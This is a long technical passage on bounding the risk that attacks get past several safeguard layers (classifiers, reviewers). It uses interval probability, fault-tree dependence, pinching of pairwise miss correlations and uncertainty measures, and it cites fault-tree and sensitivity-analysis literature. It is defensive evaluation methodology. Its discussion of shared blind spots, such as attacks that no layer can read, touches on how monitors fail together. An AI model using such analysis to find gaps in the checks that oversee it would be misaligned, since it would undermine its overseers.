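The best finding is q = 0, which means that I and O never miss the same attempt. Route A then cannot succeed, and the reduction is 0.05/0.15, or 33.3%. If I and O miss attempts independently, q is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, and the reduction is 0.046/0.15, or 30.7%. If I misses every attempt that O misses, q is 0.05 and the interval does not change.

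Finding a strong correlation narrows the bounds so little because the baseline already allowed for it. The upper bound of 0.15 assumes that everything that gets past O also gets past R and I. A test that finds complete overlap between I and O confirms part of that assumption, but doesn't show whether R also misses everything O misses. A developer who suspects that two classifiers share most of their blind spots should therefore expect to learn little about the system risk by measuring that pair alone, although the result might be a good reason to replace one of them.

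The calculation for R and O is the same, except that if they are independent, q = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the reduction is 30%.

If R and I are independent, q = 0.008 and the reduction is 0.042/0.15, or 28%. R and I can both miss up to 0.08 of attempts, but O misses only 0.05, so the route's upper bound is the smaller of q and 0.05. Once q reaches 0.05, measuring R–I no longer narrows the interval. This happens at a phi of about 0.52, well short of the largest possible overlap. By contrast, measuring a pair that includes O, the layer with the lowest miss rate on the route, narrows the interval unless the overlap is complete.

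None of these measurements raises the lower bound. To show that route A succeeds at least some of the time, the developer would need to know how often all three layers miss together.

### Layers on different routes

O is on route A and J is on route B, and an attempt can cause harm only if at least one of them misses it. The probability that at least one misses is 0.05 + 0.10 − q, where q is now the probability that both miss. The system risk is therefore at most 0.15 − q. It reaches this limit if every attempt that O misses also gets past R and I, and every attempt that J misses also gets past L.

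Correlation therefore has the opposite effect here from the one it has within a route. If O and J never miss the same attempt, the interval stays at [0, 0.15]. If they miss independently, q = 0.005 and the upper bound falls by only 3.3%, to 0.145. If J also misses every attempt that O misses, the upper bound falls by 33.3%, to 0.10.

The same argument works for every pair of layers on different routes. If their miss rates are x and y, the system risk cannot exceed x + y − q. For O and L this bound is 0.18 − q, which is below the baseline only when q exceeds 0.03. If O and L are independent, q is only 0.05 × 0.13 = 0.0065, so the upper bound doesn't fall. L misses 0.13 of attempts but J lets through only 0.10, so J stops at least 0.03 of attempts that L misses. O's misses can overlap with these without lowering the highest possible risk. Even complete overlap, at q = 0.05, lowers the upper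 bound only to 0.13, a reduction of 13.3%.

The margin is largest for R and L, whose joint miss rate would have to be above 0.08, out of a possible 0.10, before the interval narrowed at all.

This makes most pairs of layers on different routes poor candidates for measurement. Six of the ten pairs in the example span different routes, and for five of them, finding that the layers are independent would remove nothing. The exception is the pair of strongest layers, one from each route. It could be worth measuring if there were reason to expect a strong positive correlation, for instance because both layers were versions of the same model.

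### When the miss rates are uncertain too

Evaluators estimate miss rates from samples, so they know them only roughly. Suppose an attack must get past a classifier that misses between 0.05 and 0.15 of attacks and a reviewer who misses between 0.05 and 0.10. If the evaluators know nothing about the dependence between the two, the probability that both miss the same attack is between 0 and 0.10, the smaller of the two upper limits. They can now pinch, or fix, any of three items: the classifier's miss rate, the reviewer's miss rate, or the dependence between them.

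| Pinched item | Target | Risk interval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Independence | 0.0025–0.015 | 87.5% |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 0.075 | 0–0.075 | 25% |
| Classifier's miss rate | 0.10 | 0–0.10 | 0% |

The classifier is not necessarily the better one to study, even though its miss rate has the wider range. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, and the reviewer's could still be 0.10, so learning that the classifier's is also 0.10 does not lower the highest possible risk.

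These pinches use nominal values, and other values give different results. If either miss rate were 0.05, the uncertainty in the risk would fall by 50%, so the pinching range for each miss rate is 0–50%. When the miss rates are uncertain, pinching the dependence means fixing phi, because fixing the joint miss rate would fix the risk itself. If the classifier and the reviewer never missed the same attack, the risk would be exactly 0 and the uncertainty would fall by 100%. The least helpful finding would be a phi of about 0.79, which would leave the risk between 0.040 and 0.10 and reduce the uncertainty by 40%. The dependence's range of 40–100% overlaps slightly with the range for the miss rates, but the dependence is clearly the better item to study here.

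The formula for phi contains each miss rate more than once, which can cause the same double counting as a repeated event in a fault tree. Ferson and colleagues give an example with probabilities of 4.5–5.5% and 0.5–1.5% and a correlation of 0.2. Applying interval arithmetic directly puts the joint probability between 0.312% and 0.642%. Dividing the intervals into small pieces and combining the results narrows this to 0.315–0.637%. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues offer a shortcut. The joint probability never falls when either individual probability rises, so putting both low ends into the formula and then both high ends gives the same narrower range.

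### The pressure tank again

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues applied their method to the pressure tank that Ferson and colleagues had analysed. The tank ruptures if its shell fails, if the relay that controls the pump fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with at least one of three backup parts: an on-switch, a second relay and a timer. The tree therefore has four OR gates and one AND gate.

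They gave each component an interval for its failure probability, such as 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the pressure switch, and calculated the probability of rupture under three sets of assumptions about dependence.

| Dependence | Probability of rupture |
|---|---|
| All independent | 2.950 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.053 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mixed | 2.949 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.551 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All unknown | 2.499 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.905 × 10⁻⁴ |

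The mixed case makes a different assumption at each gate. The shell's failure is independent of everything else, the second relay and the timer are perfectly dependent, and the pressure switch has a phi of 0.15 with the failure of the backup parts. The on-switch has a phi between −0.2 and 0.2 with the relay and timer, and the dependence between the pump relay and the AND branch is unknown. These assumptions narrow the interval by 78% compared with leaving every dependence unknown, while full independence narrows it by 93%.

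Miralles-Dolz and colleagues changed all the dependences together, so their results do not show which one matters most. But each component appears only once in the tree, so it is easy to use their figures to fix the dependence at one gate at a time. Assuming independence at the AND gate alone lowers the upper bound from 1.905 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.05 × 10⁻⁵ and narrows the interval by 91%. Assuming it instead at the gate that joins the shell to the rest of the system narrows the interval by 2.7%. Doing the same at any of the other three OR gates makes no noticeable difference.

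The AND gate matters most because it is the only place where the design relies on redundancy. When failures are rare, the probability that either of two components fails is close to the sum of their failure probabilities, almost regardless of how much the failures overlap, but the probability that both fail can be anything from zero to the smaller of the two probabilities. However, assuming independence gives a favourable result. If the pressure switch and its backup turned out to be perfectly dependent, fixing that dependence would narrow the interval by only 15%.

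Ferson and colleagues nearly made this comparison in their original version, which used exact failure probabilities. With a mixture of known and unknown dependences, they put the probability of rupture between 3.499 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.504 × 10⁻⁵. When they changed only the AND gate, from a correlation of 0.15 to unknown dependence, the upper bound rose to 1.35 × 10⁻⁴. Making all the other dependences unknown as well does not raise it further.

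Both teams used a correlation of 0.15 at the AND gate, but they meant different things by it. Ferson and colleagues used the Frank model, a formula that allows any correlation from −1 to 1 whatever the individual probabilities. Under this model, a correlation of 0.15 makes a joint failure at this gate only about 12% more likely than it would be under independence. With the same component probabilities, a phi of 0.15 makes a joint failure about 1,300 times as likely as under independence and would raise their upper bound to about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵. A report that two safeguards have a correlation of 0.15 is not much use unless it also gives the formula or, better, the joint miss rate.

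### Dependence between estimates

*Uncertainty Analysis in Fault Tree Models with Dependent Basic Events* (Pedroni and Zio, 2013) distinguishes dependence between events from dependence between the estimates of their probabilities. Two classifiers might miss inputs independently, but if the developer estimated both miss rates on the same unusually easy test set, both estimates would be too low.

An analyst who uses plain intervals for the miss rates does not need to model dependence between the estimates, because the bounds already allow both rates to be at their highest together. This dependence matters when the analyst describes the uncertainty about each miss rate with a distribution or a p-box. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues write that, as far as they know, few analysts have addressed the issue and most assume the estimates are independent.

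They also analyzed a version of the pressure tank in which the relays and the timer are described by p-boxes based on the number of failures in a limited number of trials. Suppose the tank's rupture probability must be no more than 10⁻⁴. If all the failures are independent, the probability that the tank meets this requirement is between 0.969 and 1. In the mixed case, it is between 0.88 and 1. With every dependence unknown, it is between 0 and 1, so the analysis gives no information about whether the tank complies.

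### Models without a fault tree

Some risk models are too complicated to write as AND and OR gates. An analyst may have only code that takes inputs and returns a loss. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends the linear program to these black-box models.

The method divides the distribution of each uncertain input into slices of known probability, each covering a range of values. A cell combines one slice from each input. The analyst searches for the lowest and highest output the model can produce within each cell. The probabilities of the cells are unknown, but the probabilities of all the cells that share a slice must add up to that slice's known probability. A linear program then finds the lowest and highest probability that the output exceeds a chosen level. The 32 outcomes in the five-layer example are the cells of a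 simple case, where each layer has two slices, "miss" and "stop".

Iskandar's example concerns how many animals to test before accepting an imported herd. Four inputs are uncertain: the probability that an animal is infected, the cost of an outbreak, the test's sensitivity (how often it detects infected animals) and its specificity (how often it clears healthy ones). The infection probability and the outbreak cost have p-boxes because little is known about them. The cost has a mean of 10 million but could be anywhere from 5 to 20 million. Sensitivity and specificity have exact distributions. Dividing each input into 20 slices gives 160,000 cells.

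Eleven scenarios vary the assumptions about dependence. In all of them, the lower bound on the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million is 0. The upper bound varies, as these six scenarios show:

| Infection and outbreak cost | Sensitivity and specificity | Between the two pairs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | Independent | 0.477 |
| Unknown | Independent | Independent | 0.502 |
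| Independent | Unknown | Independent | 0.475 |
| Unknown | Unknown | Independent | 0.500 |
| Independent | Specified correlation | Independent | 0.475 |
| Independent | Specified correlation | Unknown | 0.525 |

Some of Iskandar's rows can be compared as pinches, although Iskandar doesn't present them that way. When the dependence is unknown both between infection and outbreak cost and between sensitivity and specificity, the upper bound is 0.500. Fixing the first pair as independent lowers it to 0.475, a reduction of 5%. Fixing the second pair instead leaves it almost unchanged at 0.502. The dependence between the two pairs has the largest effect. Assuming independence there lowers the upper bound from 0.525 to 0.475, or by 9.5%, probably because the worst losses occur when a common infection and an expensive outbreak coincide with a test that performs badly.

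Differences of 0.002 in this table should not be treated as meaningful. Replacing independence with "unknown" dependence can only widen an exact interval, but the published upper bound falls by 0.002 in two places, so the calculation must contain some numerical error.

Dependence matters much less here than in the pressure tank. Even when everything is independent, the probability of a large loss could be anything from 0 to 0.477, because the infection probability and the outbreak cost are so uncertain. Measuring dependence would therefore be a poor first step. A developer who has only vague estimates of the layers' miss rates should include those rates among the items to pinch, since either the rates or the dependences could turn out to be better to measure first.

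The method's main limitation is how much computing it needs. Iskandar calculates that 20 inputs with five slices each would produce about 9.5 × 10¹³ cells, and the analyst would have to find the lowest and highest output in every one. Iskandar suggests running the model on a sample of the cells or replacing it with a faster approximation. But a sample could miss the cells with the worst losses, and the result would then no longer be a guaranteed bound. Safeguard layers are easier to handle because each has only two possible results, so 20 layers have about a million outcomes. The analyst also knows without running a model which of those outcomes lead to harm.

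## Several layers on one route and the choice of a set of pairs

The table of ten pairs gives the value of each measurement on its own, but the result of one test can make another worthless or much more useful. A developer with time for two or three tests therefore can't just take the top rows. Because Route A has three layers, measuring every pair of them may still leave its risk uncertain.

### From pairs to triples

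Route A succeeds when R, I and O all miss the same attempt, which happens with probability t. We write P(RI) for the joint miss rate of R and I, and likewise for the other pairs.

Three layers can't all miss more often than any two of them both miss, so t is at most the smallest of the three pairwise joint miss rates.

The main lower limit on t comes from overlap between the layers' misses. I misses 0.08 of attempts, and R and O each miss some of those same attempts. If P(RI) and P(IO) add up to more than 0.08, these two groups must overlap, and all three layers miss the attempts in the overlap. So t is at least P(RI) + P(IO) − P(I). The same argument applies to R's misses and to O's.

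There is one more upper limit. By the inclusion–exclusion rule, the probability that at least one layer misses equals the three miss rates added together, minus the three joint miss rates, plus t. This can't exceed 1. The full limits are therefore:

- t is at least the largest of 0, P(RI) + P(RO) − P(R), P(RI) + P(IO) − P(I), and P(RO) + P(IO) − P(O).
- t is at most the smallest of P(RI), P(RO), P(IO), and 1 − P(R) − P(I) − P(O) + P(RI) + P(RO) + P(IO).

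The last expression matters only for layers that miss very often. For R, I and O it is never below 0.77.

No tighter limits are possible. Three layers have eight joint outcomes, and once the miss rates and joint miss rates are fixed, t determines the probability of all eight. None of these probabilities is negative for any t within the limits. Wong and Ben Chaouch (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes*, work through a case with event probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and correlations of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. In their solver's solution, all three events happen together with probability 0.169. They note that such solutions are generally not unique, and by the limits above, any value from 0.143 to 0.196 would fit the same event probabilities and correlations.

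### Independent in pairs but not together

Suppose tests show that R, I and O are independent in every pair. The joint miss rates are then 0.008 for R–I, 0.005 for R–O and 0.004 for I–O. All the lower limits are zero or negative, so t is between 0 and 0.004. If the three layers were fully independent, t would be 0.0004, a tenth of the highest possible value.

In 10,000 attempts, I and O would both miss 40. Under full independence, R would miss 4 of those 40, but the pair results are also consistent with R missing all of them or none. R might miss all 40 if they were written in a cipher that no layer could read. For the pair counts to stay the same, R would then have to overlap with I and with O slightly less than usual on other attempts.

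Two coin tosses show the same thing. Suppose the three events are that the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. Any two of these events are independent, but all three happen together with probability 1/4, whereas full independence would give 1/8. Ramachandra and Natarajan note that one of the earliest examples of this kind is credited to Bernstein.

They also show how far pairwise independence can be from full independence when there are more events. If events are pairwise independent, the probability that they all happen is at most the product of the two smallest individual probabilities. In one of their examples, with twelve events, this limit is 0.0064 and can be reached. The usual shortcut of multiplying all twelve probabilities gives about 0.0000027, which could be too low by a factor of more than 2,000 even if someone had tested all 66 pairs and found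 every one independent.

The lower bound is no more helpful, because for three pairwise independent layers it stays at zero unless the two highest miss rates add up to more than 1. Ramachandra and Natarajan also cite a 2012 result by Benjamini and colleagues that it can be impossible for equally likely events, each with a probability of at most 1/2, to all happen together, even if every smaller group of them is fully independent.

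In the five-layer example, finding I–O independent is enough to give the upper limit of 0.004, and finding the other two pairs independent adds nothing. To learn more about route A, the developer would have to measure t, the rate at which all three layers miss together. Knowing t alone leaves the system risk between t and t + 0.10, a range a third narrower than the baseline for any t. If t and L–J both matched independence, the risk would be between 0.013 and 0.0134.

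### When strong overlap settles the triple

Pair results can be much more informative when the overlaps are large. Suppose R misses everything that I misses, so P(RI) is 0.08, and 0.04 of attempts get past both I and O. R misses those attempts too, so t is exactly 0.04. The system risk is then between 0.04 and 0.14, a range 33.3% narrower than before. The R–I result alone would not have narrowed the range, and the I–O result alone would have narrowed it by only 6.7%.

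Two results together can narrow the range of t even when neither does so alone. Suppose R misses everything that I misses and everything that O misses. The R–I result alone leaves t anywhere from 0 to 0.05, and so does the R–O result. With both results, we know that I's misses (0.08 of attempts) and O's misses (0.05) all fall within the 0.10 that R misses. Since 0.08 and 0.05 add up to 0.13, I's and O's misses must overlap on at least 0.03 of attempts, so t is between 0.03 and 0.05.

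This is a reason to choose two pairs that share the strongest layer. Testing R–O and I–O always narrows the range for route A by at least half, although neither test guarantees any reduction by itself. If either overlap is small, the upper limit on t is low. If both are large, they must share some of O's misses, so the lower limit rises. The range narrows least when both joint miss rates are 0.025, which leaves t between 0 and 0.025. Testing R–I and I–O guarantees a reduction of only 20% for route A, and testing R–I and R–O guarantees none.

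### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) applies the same distinction to pieces of information. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each is worth less once you have the other. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is most likely when the two are close, and you need both readings to know whether they are.

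Chen and Waggoner measure value by the expected improvement in a decision, which requires a probability for each possible finding. Interval widths don't require these probabilities, but the same distinction applies to them. The reductions below are for the whole five-layer system when every listed pair turns out to be independent.

| Pairs measured | Single reductions added up | Actual reduction |
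|---|---|---|
| L–J, I–O | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| L–J, O–J | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| I–O, R–O | 60.7% | 30.7% |
| I–O, R–O, R–I | 88.7% | 30.7% |
| All ten pairs | 158.7% | 97.3% |

L–J and I–O add up exactly because they limit different parts of the risk. L–J fixes the risk from route B, and I–O lowers the maximum risk from route A.

The three pairs on route A are substitutes here because each one puts an upper bound on the same quantity, t, and only the lowest bound matters.

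Measuring O–J, which has one layer on each route, is no longer useful once either L–J or I–O has been measured. It lowered the baseline's upper bound only because that bound could be reached only if every miss by O and every miss by J caused harm. Once L–J or I–O rules this out, O and J can share some harmless misses without affecting the highest possible risk.

If every pair in the system is independent, testing only L–J and I–O therefore narrows the risk as much as testing all ten pairs. In both cases, the risk could still be anywhere from 0.013 to 0.017. The other eight tests would help only if some of the pairs turned out not to be independent.

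Whether two pairs are substitutes or complements depends on the results, so a developer can't sort the pairs into fixed groups before testing. R–I and I–O are substitutes if all the layers are independent, but they were complements in the case where layer R missed everything that layer I missed.

### Waiting for the last result

Suppose the developer measures L–J first and finds that the two are independent, which puts the system risk between 0.013 and 0.063. I–O is the natural next test, since it gives the largest further reduction if the remaining pairs are also independent. The value of a third test depends on the I–O result.

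If I and O are also independent, the upper bound falls to 0.017. Measuring R–O could lower it further only if R and O missed the same attempts less often than independence implies. A developer with a 2% limit could stop testing, because the whole interval is below that limit.

Suppose the I–O test instead gives a phi of 0.43, a value taken from published measurements of AI safeguards. The joint miss rate is then

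0.004 + 0.43 × √(0.08 × 0.92 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.029.

| | I–O independent | I–O with phi 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| After L–J and I–O | 0.013–0.017 | 0.013–0.042 |
| If R–O is then independent | 0.013–0.017 | 0.013–0.018 |
| If R–I is then independent | 0.013–0.017 | 0.013–0.021 |

With the higher correlation, the interval's upper bound is still well above the 2% limit, and the R–O dependency is now worth measuring. If R and O proved independent, the interval would lose 83% of its remaining width and its upper bound would fall below the limit. If R and I proved independent instead, the upper bound would be 2.1%, still just above the limit.

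The R–O test could still leave the interval unchanged if the joint miss rate were about 0.03. If R missed everything that O missed, the risk would be between 0.029 and 0.042, and the developer would know that the system failed the 2% limit.

A developer who had ordered all three tests at the start would have wasted the third one in the first case and might have bought the wrong one in the second. Ordering tests together can save money or time, but the developer has to weigh that saving against the risk of ordering a test that turns out to be unnecessary or wrong.

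### Three ways to choose several tests

The simplest plan is a fixed ranking, in which the developer calculates each pair's reduction once and tests the pairs in order from the largest reduction to the smallest. This needs only ten calculations for five layers, but it doesn't account for substitutes. In the earlier case where L and J each missed 0.01 of attempts, the ranking at independence would be I–O, R–O, R–I and then L–J. The top two tests would remove 76.7%, because R–O adds nothing to I–O. Testing I–O and L–J instead would remove 93.3%.

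One-step-ahead selection avoids this mistake. The developer chooses the best single pair, assumes a result for it or waits for the real one, recalculates the reductions for the other pairs, and then chooses again. In the case above, the developer would choose I–O and then L–J.

Chen and Waggoner show that if the pieces of information are substitutes, efficient methods can find a set worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best one. The guarantee extends to methods that choose each item after seeing earlier results. For complements, Chen and Waggoner prove that in the worst case no method can guarantee any positive share of the best value without checking an exponential number of combinations.

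The standard example uses two fair coins and a prize for predicting whether they will match. Seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both gives the answer. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes this structure and values each signal at 0 alone and the two together at 1/4. Someone who considered the signals one at a time would see no reason to pay for either.

One-step-ahead selection can also fail on route A. Suppose the developer can run only two tests of its layers. Based on tests of earlier versions, it expects joint miss rates of 0.075 for R–I, 0.025 for R–O and 0.03 for I–O. These three values can hold at once. The baseline for route A is 0 to 0.05.

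| Tests | Possible risk on route A | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| R–O | 0–0.025 | 50% |
| I–O | 0–0.03 | 40% |
| R–I | 0–0.05 | 0% |
| R–O and I–O | 0.005–0.025 | 60% |
| R–O and R–I | 0–0.025 | 50% |
| R–I and I–O | 0.025–0.03 | 90% |

One-step-ahead selection takes R–O first and then I–O, for a reduction of 60%. The best set leaves out R–O and includes R–I, which seems to have no value on its own. Layer R stops only 0.005 of the attempts that layer I misses. Since 0.03 of all attempts get past both I and O, at least 0.025 must get past all three layers.

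The problem remains with route B included. If the developer already knew that L–J was 0.013, measuring R–O and then any other route A pair would leave the system interval 0.025 wide, while measuring R–I and I–O would leave it 0.018 wide.

The third plan is to check every set of pairs of a given size. It can't miss a good combination if the assumed results are right. This is easy for five layers, but ten layers have 45 pairs and about 1.2 million sets of five pairs, and the lowest and highest risk must be calculated for each set. Ferson and colleagues warn that the best possible bounds become very hard to find in general as systems grow, though wider bounds that are still certain to contain the risk take little computation.

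The best compromise is probably to search all sets of two or three pairs, run one test from the best set, and then search again using the result. This finds complements that a single-pair ranking would miss, and the developer doesn't have to commit to assumptions that the first test may disprove.

### Results that can't occur together

Searching over sets requires assuming a result for each pair, and some combinations of results are impossible even though each result is possible alone. For example, the lower limit on t cannot exceed its upper limit, so P(RI) must be at least P(RO) + P(IO) − P(O).

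Suppose R–O and I–O each have a joint miss rate of 0.04. O misses 0.05 of all attempts, and R and I each catch only 0.01 of all attempts within that share. The joint miss rate of R–I must therefore be at least 0.03. Independence would require 0.008, so the developer can no longer pinch R–I to independence, and the phi of R–I must be at least 0.27.

Sometimes the measurements for two pairs determine the third exactly. If I misses everything that O misses, and R misses everything that I misses, then R misses everything that O misses. P(RO) must then be 0.05, so there is no reason to test that pair.

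An example in Wong and Ben Chaouch shows how easily a conflict can go unnoticed. It has three events with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation is 0.1 between the first and second, 0.4 between the first and third, and 0.8 between the second and third. Each correlation is within the limits for its pair. But the first event almost never happens without the third, and the third almost never happens without the second. By the room argument, the first and second must happen together with probability at least 0.198. A correlation of 0.1 puts that probability at 0.158, so no joint distribution fits all three correlations.

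A correlation matrix can pass the usual test of being positive definite and still be impossible for yes/no events. *Multivariate distributions with fixed marginals and correlations* (2013) proves this for three events that each have probability 1/2. For example, three such events can't all have pairwise correlations of −0.4, although three normally distributed quantities can. At least two of any three yes/no results must be the same, which limits how often the pairs can disagree.

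Wong and Ben Chaouch recommend a linear program over all the joint outcomes, much like the one for the risk bounds but with the joint miss rates as fixed requirements. It either finds a distribution that meets every requirement or proves that none exists. *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (Fontana and Semeraro, 2017) offers another method, which also gives the range of each correlation. Ramachandra and Natarajan note that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Five layers have only 32 joint outcomes, so the check takes almost no time.

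Real data can also contain conflicts if the results come from separate tests, because the tests may have used different kinds of attack or too few inputs. The pair counts are always consistent if the developer runs all the layers on the same inputs and counts their misses. When the linear program finds no solution, the developer should check for these problems before using the figures to choose another test.

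Either of two assumptions can always hold for every pair of layers at once. The first is that every pair is independent, which is the case when all the layers are fully independent. The second is that every pair's joint miss rate is larger than independence implies by the same factor. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove that this is possible for any factor up to 1 divided by the largest miss rate of any single layer, which is about 7.7 in the five-layer example.

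A factor of 5 would arise, for example, if one attempt in five were hard and the layers caught all the others. Suppose that R misses 50% of hard attempts, I misses 40% and O misses 25%, independently of one another. Every pair's joint miss rate is then 5 times what it would be if misses were independent across all attempts, and t is 25 times as high, at 0.01.

The developer can use this case to check a choice of tests based on independence. L–J would be 0.065 and I–O would be 0.02, so the system risk would be between 0.065 and 0.085, a reduction of 86.7%. R–O and R–I would still add nothing.

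## What should count as less uncertainty

All the rankings so far measure uncertainty by the width of the risk interval, but some other measures change which test looks best. Ferson and Tucker think that no single number suits every purpose, because it has to summarise a whole interval or p-box. Aughenbaugh and Paredis found no consensus on the best measure, and researchers are still proposing new ones. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) proposes one such measure and argues that ignorance needs richer representations than ordinary probability distributions.

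### Measures based on the ends of the interval

A developer who cares only about the worst case could use the upper endpoint of the interval instead of its width.

Measuring the joint miss rate of L and J, q, reduces the width by 66.7% whatever q is, but its effect on the upper endpoint depends on q. The upper endpoint falls from 0.15 to q + 0.05, a reduction of 66.7% if L and J never miss together and no reduction if L misses everything that J misses. L–J is therefore no longer certain to come first when pairs are ranked by the upper endpoint. Finding I and O independent would lower the upper endpoint to 0.104, and measuring L–J would lower it further only if q is below 0.054, which corresponds to a phi of about 0.41.

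So bad news can count as less uncertainty if we measure the interval's width, but not if we measure its upper endpoint. A developer who already knew the risk was at most 0.15 and learns that it is at least 0.10 knows much more than before, but the worst case is the same.

A third option is the ratio of the upper endpoint to the lower one, or the logarithm of that ratio. Either suits very small risks, where the difference between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand may matter a lot but barely affects the width. If L and J are independent, the risk is between 0.013 and 0.063, a ratio of 4.8.

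The trouble is that the baseline starts at zero, so its ratio is infinite. It stays infinite after a test of any single pair except L–J. An analyst can replace zero with a small floor, such as one in a million, but the choice of floor can decide the ranking. In the earlier variant where L and J each miss only 0.01 of attempts, the reductions are:

| Measure | L–J independent | I–O independent |
|---|---|---|
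| Width | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Log ratio, floor of 0.0001 | 2.8% | 22.7% |
| Log ratio, floor of 0.000001 | 43.5% | 13.2% |

With the lower floor, L–J moves to first place because it raises the lowest possible risk from 0.000001 to 0.0001, which counts as two orders of magnitude. That matters only if someone would set a risk limit that low. A sensible floor is therefore the strictest risk limit that anyone might apply to the system, since differences below it can't affect a decision.

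### Variance and entropy

Variance measures how widely values spread around their average. Entropy measures unpredictability, usually in bits. Both can describe uncertainty about whether the next attack will succeed, which is partly due to chance, or uncertainty about the system risk, which is due only to lack of knowledge.

The variance of the outcome of one attempt is a poor guide to research. If the system risk is r, this variance is r(1 − r). Suppose a developer expects a risk of 0.05, which gives a variance of 0.0475, and a study then shows that the risk is exactly 0.10. The developer now knows the risk, but the variance has risen to 0.09, so by this measure the study increased the uncertainty.

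Ferson and Tucker mention a proposal to use the largest entropy of any distribution that fits the evidence. The entropy of an attempt's outcome rises with r until r reaches 0.5, so the largest entropy occurs at the upper endpoint. Ranking the tests by this measure therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the upper endpoint.

To apply variance or entropy to the risk itself, the analyst needs a probability distribution over the interval. If the distribution is uniform, the variance is the width squared divided by 12. This gives the same ranking as the width but larger percentage reductions, because the width is squared.

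The entropy of a uniform distribution is the base-2 logarithm of its width. Entropy again gives the same order, but percentage reductions in it are meaningless because they depend on the unit used for the risk. With the risk written as a fraction, finding L and J independent changes the entropy from −2.74 to −4.32, which the usual formula reports as a reduction of −58%. With the risk written as a percentage, the same finding gives +41%. Analysts can avoid the problem by reporting the difference in entropy, which is 1.58 bits in either unit. Finding I and O independent reduces entropy by 0.53 bits.

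For the original miss rates, the measures compare as follows. Overlap here means the largest joint miss rate the pair can have.

| Measure | L–J independent | L–J overlap | I–O independent | I–O overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 66.7% | 66.7% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Upper endpoint | 58.0% | 0% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Log ratio, floor of 0.001 | 68.5% | 91.9% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Variance of a uniform risk | 88.9% | 88.9% | 51.9% | 0% |
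| Largest entropy of the outcome | 44.4% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |

If both pairs are independent, L–J wins on every measure. The measures differ in the value they assign to a finding of strong overlap between L and J, which ranges from zero to 92%.

Ferson and Tucker prefer breadth, meaning the width of an interval or the area of a p-box, because it measures only ignorance. Entropy may not reflect ignorance at all. In their example, which adds two uncertain numbers, one of the numbers, B, is normal with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean. Every distribution B might have has the same entropy, 2.047 bits, so learning the mean would not reduce it. Breadth does not measure variability, since it is zero for every precise distribution, however spread out. Alvarez (2009), in *Reduction of uncertainty using sensitivity analysis methods for infinite random sets*, also asks how best to use resources to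 narrow an interval between a lower and an upper probability, and uses a measure similar to breadth called "nonspecificity".

### Whether the shares should add up to 100%

Many specialists in sensitivity analysis measure uncertainty by variance because they can divide it among the inputs. Andrea Saltelli sets out the case in a tutorial in *Sensitivity Analysis of Model Output* (Hanson and Hemez, 2005), a volume of conference papers. Suppose you could learn the true value of one input and wanted the output's variance to fall as much as possible. You don't know in advance what the value will be, so you average over the possibilities. The best input to choose is the one with the largest first-order index:

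Sᵢ = V[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / V(Y).

Here Y is the output, Xᵢ is the input, E is an average and V is a variance. The numerator is how much the average output varies as the input changes. An index of 0.25 means that learning the input would reduce the output's variance by 25% on average, according to mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, a guide to statistical software.

The method works for any model, including one whose code the analyst can't inspect. It also answers a question the analyst has stated in advance. Saltelli thinks stating the question first is important because analysts who set out only to "find the most important factors" can apply several tests, get several rankings and have no way to choose between them.

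In the five-layer example, suppose that route A's risk is uniform from 0 to 0.05, route B's is uniform from 0 to 0.10, the two are unrelated, and no attempt succeeds on both routes. The system risk is then the sum of the two. Route B accounts for 80% of the variance and 66.7% of the width, and route A accounts for the rest. Route B's share of the variance is larger than its share of the width because the variances are proportional to the squares of the widths.

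Both sets of shares add up to 100% because the risks simply add. Ferson and Tucker's objection concerns cases where risks combine in other ways. They were answering the researcher Andres, who had argued that at most ten inputs can be influential if each must contribute at least 10% of the uncertainty. That argument assumes that uncertainty divides into shares.

Ferson and Tucker use the term "anova myth", after analysis of variance, for the belief that every kind of uncertainty must divide up the way variance does. Their counterexample multiplies three factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 2, so the product lies between 0 and 8. Fixing any one factor at its midpoint, 1, narrows the product to between 0 and 4, so each factor accounts for 50% of the uncertainty. With twenty factors, each would still account for 50%.

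Andres had compared influential inputs to the few influential members of Canada's House of Commons. Ferson and Tucker respond with the United States Senate, where any senator can hold up a bill by filibuster, so all one hundred can be influential at once. Layers on the same route are a bit like those senators, because any one of them can stop an attack, and a single layer that never missed would bring the route's risk to zero. The ten single-pair reductions in the five-layer example can therefore add up to 158.7% without any error.

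The 50% figure comes from pinching the factor at its nominal value. If the factor turned out to be 2, the product would still range from 0 to 8, and if it turned out to be 0, no uncertainty would remain. Pinching any of the factors can therefore reduce uncertainty by anywhere from 0 to 100%, which is a less striking result than 50% but supports the same conclusion.

Variance doesn't divide neatly among the factors in this example either. If the three factors are independent and uniform, each has a first-order index of 24%, which leaves 27% of the variance to interactions. Saltelli's tutorial also defines a total index, which includes every interaction involving the input and is 43% for each factor, or 130% for all three. With ten factors, each first-order index is 2% and each total index is 26%, and the total indices add up to 265%. So the myth is a fair criticism of Andres but not of Saltelli,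 who states that first-order indices can add up to less than 100%.

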